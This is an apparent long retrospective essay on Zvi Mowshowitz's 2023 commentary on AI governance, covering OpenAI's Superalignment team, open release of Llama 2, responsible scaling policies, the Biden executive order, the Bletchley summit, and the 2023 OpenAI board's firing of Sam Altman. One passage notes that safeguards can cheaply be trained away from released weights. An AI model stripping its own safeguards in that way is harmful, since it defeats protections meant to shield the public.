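OpenAI made a more concrete promise in July. It set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and planned to build an AI that could do alignment research. Mowshowitz welcomed the money and the admission that nobody yet had a solution. He was skeptical of the plan because an AI capable of doing the research would already be dangerous, and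 people would have to trust its work before they knew how to control it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

Later in July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test models before release, protect the models' weights, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Mowshowitz explained in November that he found such pledges useful even though they weren't binding, because once companies had published their policies, outsiders could compare them, press for better ones, and ask governments to make the good parts law.

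### Llama 2 and open release

In the same week, Meta, one of the seven companies, released Llama 2, a language model whose weights almost anyone could download and use for free. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission. Mowshowitz had been hostile to open release since *AI #1*, where he called Musk's original plan to make OpenAI's work open source "the worst possible idea".

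There is a serious case for open release, since researchers can study an open model without asking its maker and small companies can build on it without depending on a few large ones. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz discussed a response to the order by Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, who doubted that anyone could keep capable AI away from bad actors. They preferred defending the likely targets, for example by securing software and the supply of dangerous biological materials. That would help even if AI added little to these threats.

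Mowshowitz agreed about the defenses but thought they would not be enough against the most capable models. Many opponents of regulation wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself. He argued that this cannot work once the weights are public, because people will modify the model and use it for anything it can be made to do. Checking every use would also take far more intrusive surveillance than watching a few large data centers. Anthropic's safety policy supports part of this argument, estimating that someone with the weights could almost certainly train away a model's safeguards for 1 percent of the original training cost.

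None of this shows that Llama 2 itself was dangerous. It was weaker than GPT-4, which Mowshowitz did not think was likely to be a threat to humanity. By November he was describing the issue as one of degree. He wrote in *On the UK Summit* that the question was "at what threshold we must stop open sourcing", but he did not say where the threshold was. He thought companies should find ways for researchers to study models safely without releasing them to everyone. He offered little to people who feared concentrated power, since he was more afraid of giving everyone access to AIs that would compete in ways people could not survive.

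### Responsible scaling policies

METR, the former ARC team, spent 2023 developing a way for companies to say in advance when they would stop scaling. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a statement of the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which continuing would be too dangerous. This partly answered Aaronson's question about when scaling would be safe.

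Anthropic published the first one on September 19. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic put its current models at ASL-2 and promised to test for signs of ASL-3 every time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold. One test was a set of survival tasks like ARC's. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the danger threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic would then have to stop training unless the ASL-3 protections were in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

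Mowshowitz gave his full assessment in December, in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. He was impressed that Anthropic had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But he disliked the name, which implied that companies should keep scaling by default and that they knew how to do it responsibly. He would have preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments". He also thought it was a mistake to wait until a model reached ASL-3 before defining ASL-4, the level where he expected models to threaten everyone.

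He was most critical of Anthropic's emergency procedure. Anthropic planned to stop taking new customers and assess the risk if it discovered that a model already in use was more capable than tests had shown. Mowshowitz wanted it to shut the model down immediately and assess the risk afterwards, even if this angered customers. If a model unexpectedly reached ASL-4 during training, he wanted Anthropic to delete the weights automatically, because the temptation to keep them would be great. He also wanted companies to show why they needed to build any model at ASL-4 or above, as well as how they would contain it.

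He thought the other companies' policies were worse. He ranked OpenAI's second but found it vague, and he read Meta's and Inflection's as polite refusals to act responsibly.

The people behind RSPs did not claim the policies were sufficient. METR expected voluntary commitments to fall short. Christiano, who had helped refine the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a policy like Anthropic's made a pause more likely but was no substitute for regulation. Events have supported this view. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which Williams and Freund call the most significant update so far in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, dropped the unconditional promise to pause. One of the people who developed the idea with METR defended the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and asked readers to treat such policies as works in progress rather than "sacred cows".

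### The Executive Order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30. Mowshowitz read all of its nearly 20,000 words and said in *On the Executive Order* that it mostly told government employees to write reports. He was pleased with a few firmer measures, including easier immigration for skilled workers and tighter screening of synthetic DNA and similar materials.

The part he cared about most was a rule requiring anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to tell the government and describe their safety precautions. They could then continue. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* gives GPT-4's rumored total as about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Mowshowitz considered the threshold reasonable. One reader of *On the Executive Order* thought it was far too high, since few companies trained models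 even a millionth of that size and filing a report would be little burden for them.

His main criticism was the order's definition of AI. He thought it might miss a system that chose its own objectives but include an automatic toilet flusher. He asked GPT-4 for a better definition and preferred the result. He also noticed that the statement of purpose did not mention existential risk, and that China was missing from the list of countries the administration had consulted.

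Many technologists feared that the reporting rule would grow into control over computing itself. Mowshowitz mocked the more extreme reactions. But when the investor Paul Graham worried that this was a move to regulate computing power, Mowshowitz agreed that the rule laid the groundwork, and said he knew of no other proposal that could hold back AGI until it was safe. He also thought the threshold might have to be lowered as better methods got more out of the same number of operations. Mowshowitz and the critics disagreed about whether the danger justified such control.

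President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some readers had argued that it mattered mainly because it taught lawmakers to think in terms of models, weights and training compute, and they have a good case. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the order's figure of 10^26 operations to define the models it covers.

### The Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain announced an institute to test new models, and South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. In *On the UK Summit*, Mowshowitz said he would have been thrilled by this outcome six months earlier, and that the two future summits alone made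 it a success.

Mowshowitz was disappointed that the declaration did not mention extinction. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had warned in a speech the week before that, in the most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. At the summit, Sunak avoided the subject and defended his advice that people should not lose sleep over it. Mowshowitz much preferred a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Andrew Yao. They proposed mandatory registration of models above a certain capability, including open copies, and immediate shutdown of any system that crossed agreed red lines. Mowshowitz called the statement "the real thing", though he was unsure how much influence the Chinese signatories had.

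At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, many more companies, including a Chinese one, promised to write policies like Anthropic's. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* welcomes this but complains that hardly anyone checks what the policies say or whether companies follow them. The French summit in February 2025 gave safety much less attention, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. Mowshowitz had counted the promise of more summits as a success in itself, which now looks too generous.

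### December

European negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act on December 8. Most of the law regulates AI according to its use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing. Mowshowitz had argued that this approach could not contain a sufficiently capable model. France, Germany and Italy had tried to let developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves, but the final deal imposed duties on those developers, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. If the rumors about GPT-4 are right, it is above that threshold but well below the American one. The duties for developers, which are the part of the law closest to Mowshowitz's own proposals, have applied since August 2025 and have outlasted Biden's order.

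Ten days later OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. It rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas of danger. OpenAI would not release a model still rated above Medium with safeguards in place, and would stop developing a model that reached Critical. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz said the framework exceeded his expectations and that he was glad to be arguing with OpenAI about where the limits should be. He thought the Critical thresholds were too high, because a mistake there could be fatal, and that much depended on OpenAI following the spirit of the document instead of gaming its measurements.

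OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, just before releasing its o3 model, and kept only the High and Critical levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* defends the two lower levels as a useful scale for comparing models, even though they had never stopped a release. Mowshowitz stood by nearly everything he had written in 2023. His larger complaint was that the new version applied only to dangers that somebody had already identified and could measure.

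## How did Mowshowitz explain the firing of Sam Altman, and has the explanation held up?

On the afternoon of Friday, November 17, 2023, four members of OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, over a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed his ally Greg Brockman from the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, got one minute's warning. Investors and employees spent the weekend pressing the directors to resign and bring Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research team there, and more than 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them. Ilya Sutskever,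 OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the threat, although he had voted to fire Altman. Overnight on November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay.

### The first post

In *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, published the Monday after the firing, Mowshowitz promised to stick to a numbered list of key facts and said that to a large extent nobody knew what had happened. He mentioned speculation that a secret technical advance had set off the crisis, but said there was no concrete evidence for it. Despite his promise, he also wrote that he thought the directors had "massively botched" the firing, whatever their reasons, and that Altman had handled the situation very well.

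One item on the list was less well supported than the rest. Mowshowitz wrote that "we do know" the board thought Altman was moving too fast, with too little concern for safety and too much interest in consumer products and outside companies. A LessWrong reader who had seen no concrete evidence of this asked for proof. Further down the list, Mowshowitz quoted Shear's statement that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Some readers thought "specific" left room for a general disagreement. Mowshowitz did not try to reconcile the two items.

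### The theory

On November 22 he published his explanation, *The Battle of the Board*. The New York Times had just reported a quarrel between Altman and another director, Helen Toner, and Mowshowitz built his account around it. He stressed that nobody outside knew what had motivated the board.

Mowshowitz began with OpenAI's structure. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone, but none to investors. A majority of them could take full control in a single meeting, but they did not run the company from day to day. He argued that their only real power, apart from choosing new directors, was to fire the chief executive. Doing so would be so disruptive that a chief executive could bet that the board would never dare, or take steps to make it even more painful.

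Altman could count on two of the board's six votes, his own and Brockman's. Toner worked at a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Mowshowitz thought these three wanted a more cautious company than Altman did. Sutskever held the deciding vote, and Altman was confident he had it.

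In October, Toner and two co-authors had published an academic paper on how companies and governments can show they mean what they say by making sacrifices. They judged that Anthropic had done more of this than OpenAI, and that ChatGPT had set off a race. According to the Times, Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner. He thought the paper was dangerous at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and wrote that any criticism from a director "carries a lot of weight". Senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether Toner should be removed.

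Mowshowitz doubted that Altman believed the paper mattered, and thought he was using it as a pretext to get Toner off the board. He inferred that Altman would probably have reshaped the rest of the board once she was gone, but that Sutskever's willingness to vote with the other three briefly gave the four a majority against Altman. As he saw it, they could use it immediately, with the Thanksgiving holiday coming up to ease the transition, or watch Altman finish taking control.

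The directors then refused to explain the firing. Mowshowitz guessed that they had many small examples of Altman misleading people but no decisive one, and that they expected the public to judge a list of ten examples by the weakest. He added that giving details might have exposed them to lawsuits. He still considered the silence a disaster, because the employees heard only Altman's side. Shear could not get a full explanation either, and Mowshowitz believed that Shear's threat to leave unless he got one was a major reason for the settlement.

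Mowshowitz thought the settlement had not decided who controlled OpenAI. Both sides had been willing to let the company fall apart rather than give the other side control of the board. Altman got his job back without a board seat, and D'Angelo had already voted to fire him. Mowshowitz wrote that the fight was "far from over", and that he did not know what the new directors would do or what they would find if they investigated.

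### What readers objected to

One LessWrong reader could not see why the board had to choose between firing Altman immediately and giving in to him. With a four-to-two majority, the directors could have removed Altman or Brockman from the board and left Altman in charge of the company, or appointed more directors who agreed with them. They could also have publicly backed Toner and asked Altman for a plan to catch up with Anthropic on safety.

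Another reader replied that the four were never a stable group. They had come together briefly because Altman overreached, and Sutskever changed sides within days. If Altman was determined to take over the board, milder measures would only have given him time to try again. This would explain the hurry, but not why the directors had no public explanation ready or never raised their complaints with Altman before voting.

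Readers also disagreed about Toner's paper. Mowshowitz called Altman's attempt to remove her over it a "smoking gun", but admitted that others might not see it that way. One commenter said that no board would tolerate a director who criticized the organization in public, and that a director with serious concerns should raise them privately or resign. Someone from Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, replied that Lightcone encouraged this kind of criticism. Since reasonable people can take either view, Altman's reprimand of Toner was a weak reason to fire him, and the case against him depended more on how he had tried to remove her.

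### The leaks

Evidence about that began to appear within weeks. Reporters learned that Altman had approached directors one at a time about replacing Toner, and that some directors concluded, after comparing notes, that he had misrepresented their views to each other. A person familiar with Altman's side said he admitted being "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board. Mowshowitz titled his December post on these reports *Leaks Confirm the Story*.

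The most specific version came in 2025 from the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. As Mowshowitz summarized it in *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux*, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the paper, but McCauley had not said that. Mowshowitz thought this alone justified firing Altman, because a board cannot supervise a chief executive who lies to its members to change who sits on it. Hagey's account confirmed the central claim of Mowshowitz's theory and supported it much better than the angry email had.

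Some of the leaked complaints about Altman had little to do with Toner. In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Murati and Sutskever had each gone to directors in October 2023 with concerns about how Altman treated executives. Murati denied approaching the board. She said that directors had asked for her opinion, that she had told them only what she had already told Altman, and that she had fought the firing "aggressively". In *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, Mowshowitz wrote that the newspaper's account and Murati's could both be technically true. He found it hard to believe that the executives' complaints were the main cause of the firing. If the directors feared losing two senior people, he reasoned, firing Altman was a strange way to prevent it, since others would leave with him.

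Mowshowitz had underrated Murati's part. Hagey reported that Murati had brought the board a long list of complaints, and that many of the examples Sutskever collected came with screenshots from her Slack messages. The directors were counting on her support, but when they asked her to replace Altman, they did not tell her why they had fired him. They stayed quiet in public largely to protect her as a source. This was a more concrete reason than Mowshowitz's guess in 2023 that their examples would look weak one by one.

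Mowshowitz also lowered his opinion of Altman's tactics. In November 2023 he admired how "masterfully" Altman played the politics. By 2025 he thought Altman had won because the directors handled the conflict badly. The board once had nine members, five of them loyal to Altman, not counting Sutskever, and Altman had let three allies leave without replacing them.

### The official review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. They found that the old board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, and that its public statement had described its reasons accurately. They also found that the board had acted in a hurry, without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors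 had not expected the firing to destabilize the company.

That supports the LessWrong reader who thought the board had skipped several steps. Mowshowitz did not have much confidence in the review, partly because one person the lawyers interviewed told The Washington Post that the lawyers had offered no confidential way to share information. He agreed that the directors should have expected a fight. Altman was known for winning such fights, and because he owned no shares in OpenAI, he would lose nothing if it collapsed.

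On the same day, Altman apologized for how he had dealt with a former director he believed had been harming OpenAI, writing that he should have shown "more grace and care". He did not name Toner or admit to lying, but Mowshowitz reasonably took the apology as confirmation that the dispute with her had mattered.

Altman also rejoined the board, along with three new directors who had no known background in AI. Mowshowitz then wrote that the contest was "largely over", and a year later he wrote that Altman effectively controlled the company. Sutskever and Murati both left in 2024. The old board's departure did more to decide the contest than Mowshowitz thought in November 2023.

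### Sutskever under oath

In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*, Mowshowitz quoted from the transcript of Sutskever's October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the other directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining executives, and setting them against each other. He had also written a separate document about Brockman.

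When a lawyer asked how long he had been considering Altman's removal, he answered, "At least a year." He objected to the word "planning" because removing Altman had not been feasible for most of that time. A majority of the board was friendly to Altman until several directors left.

Sutskever was thinking about removing Altman long before Toner published her paper, so the conflict cannot have begun with Altman's move against her. This corrects Mowshowitz's 2023 theory, which he had set out partly under the heading "This is a Fight For Control; Altman Started it". Altman's move may still explain why the board acted in November. Sutskever was also a driving force behind the firing, whereas Mowshowitz had treated him mainly as the vote both sides needed. In his 2025 post, Mowshowitz put Sutskever and Murati at the center and made the attempt to oust Toner a contributing cause.

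The deposition is weaker evidence about Altman's conduct than about Sutskever's motives. In one of the memo's examples, Altman had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he had heard this from Murati. In another, Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demand. Altman's response could have been deceit or ordinary indecision. Toner also disputed Sutskever's account of a brief discussion, after the firing, about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and Mowshowitz believed her.

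Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to the new material by defending Altman as "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Mowshowitz disagreed, though he still thought Altman was better than most of the people who might replace him.

In 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Sutskever had assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material, with no single damning item. That fits Mowshowitz's guess in 2023 about why the board had trouble making its case. They also reported that when the directors pressed Altman on a call after the firing to admit a pattern of deception, he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the reporters he did not remember saying it.

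Altman's account of the weekend is also disputed. In 2023 he told The Verge that he considered returning only after directors called him on Saturday morning. Mowshowitz noted this in *OpenAI: Altman Returns* without accepting or rejecting it. Altman later said he had been ready to accept the firing until other people fought back. In *OpenAI #16: A History and a Proposal*, Mowshowitz contrasted that claim with the magazine's description of a "war room" in Altman's house, where Altman said he spent more than twelve hours a day on calls.

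Toner, Murati, Sutskever and Nadella all testified when *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in spring 2026. Musk lost because he had sued too late, and the outcome did not settle why the board had fired Altman.

### Whether it was about safety

In November 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that the attempt to fire Altman was mostly about "ordinary business issues" rather than AI safety, and that he had said so at the time. This simplifies what he wrote in 2023. He said then that the fight was about control, and he warned in his first post that it was not purely a story of "doomer vs. accelerationist". But he also described the outside directors as wanting a slower, more careful company, and reported that Sutskever was worried about Altman's pace. He listed lobbying to weaken the EU AI Act and expanding OpenAI's products despite safety concerns among the actions that might have turned the board against Altman.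 In that account, the two sides were fighting for control largely because they disagreed about how cautiously to build AGI.

Good evidence supports his later view. When Toner resigned on November 29, she said the directors had acted because they could not supervise the company properly, and were "not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Mowshowitz quoted her statement in full the next day. WilmerHale likewise found that neither product safety nor the pace of development had caused the firing.

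Yet some of the alleged lies were about safety procedures. Hagey reported that Altman told the board three additions to GPT-4 had passed OpenAI's joint safety review, but Toner found that only one had. Altman also allegedly told Murati that the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from the review, but the company's top lawyer denied saying so. Sutskever concluded that such behavior "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", according to a New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quoted. Sutskever seems to have regarded Altman's honesty as part of the safety problem, which is closer to what Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 than to how he later remembered it.
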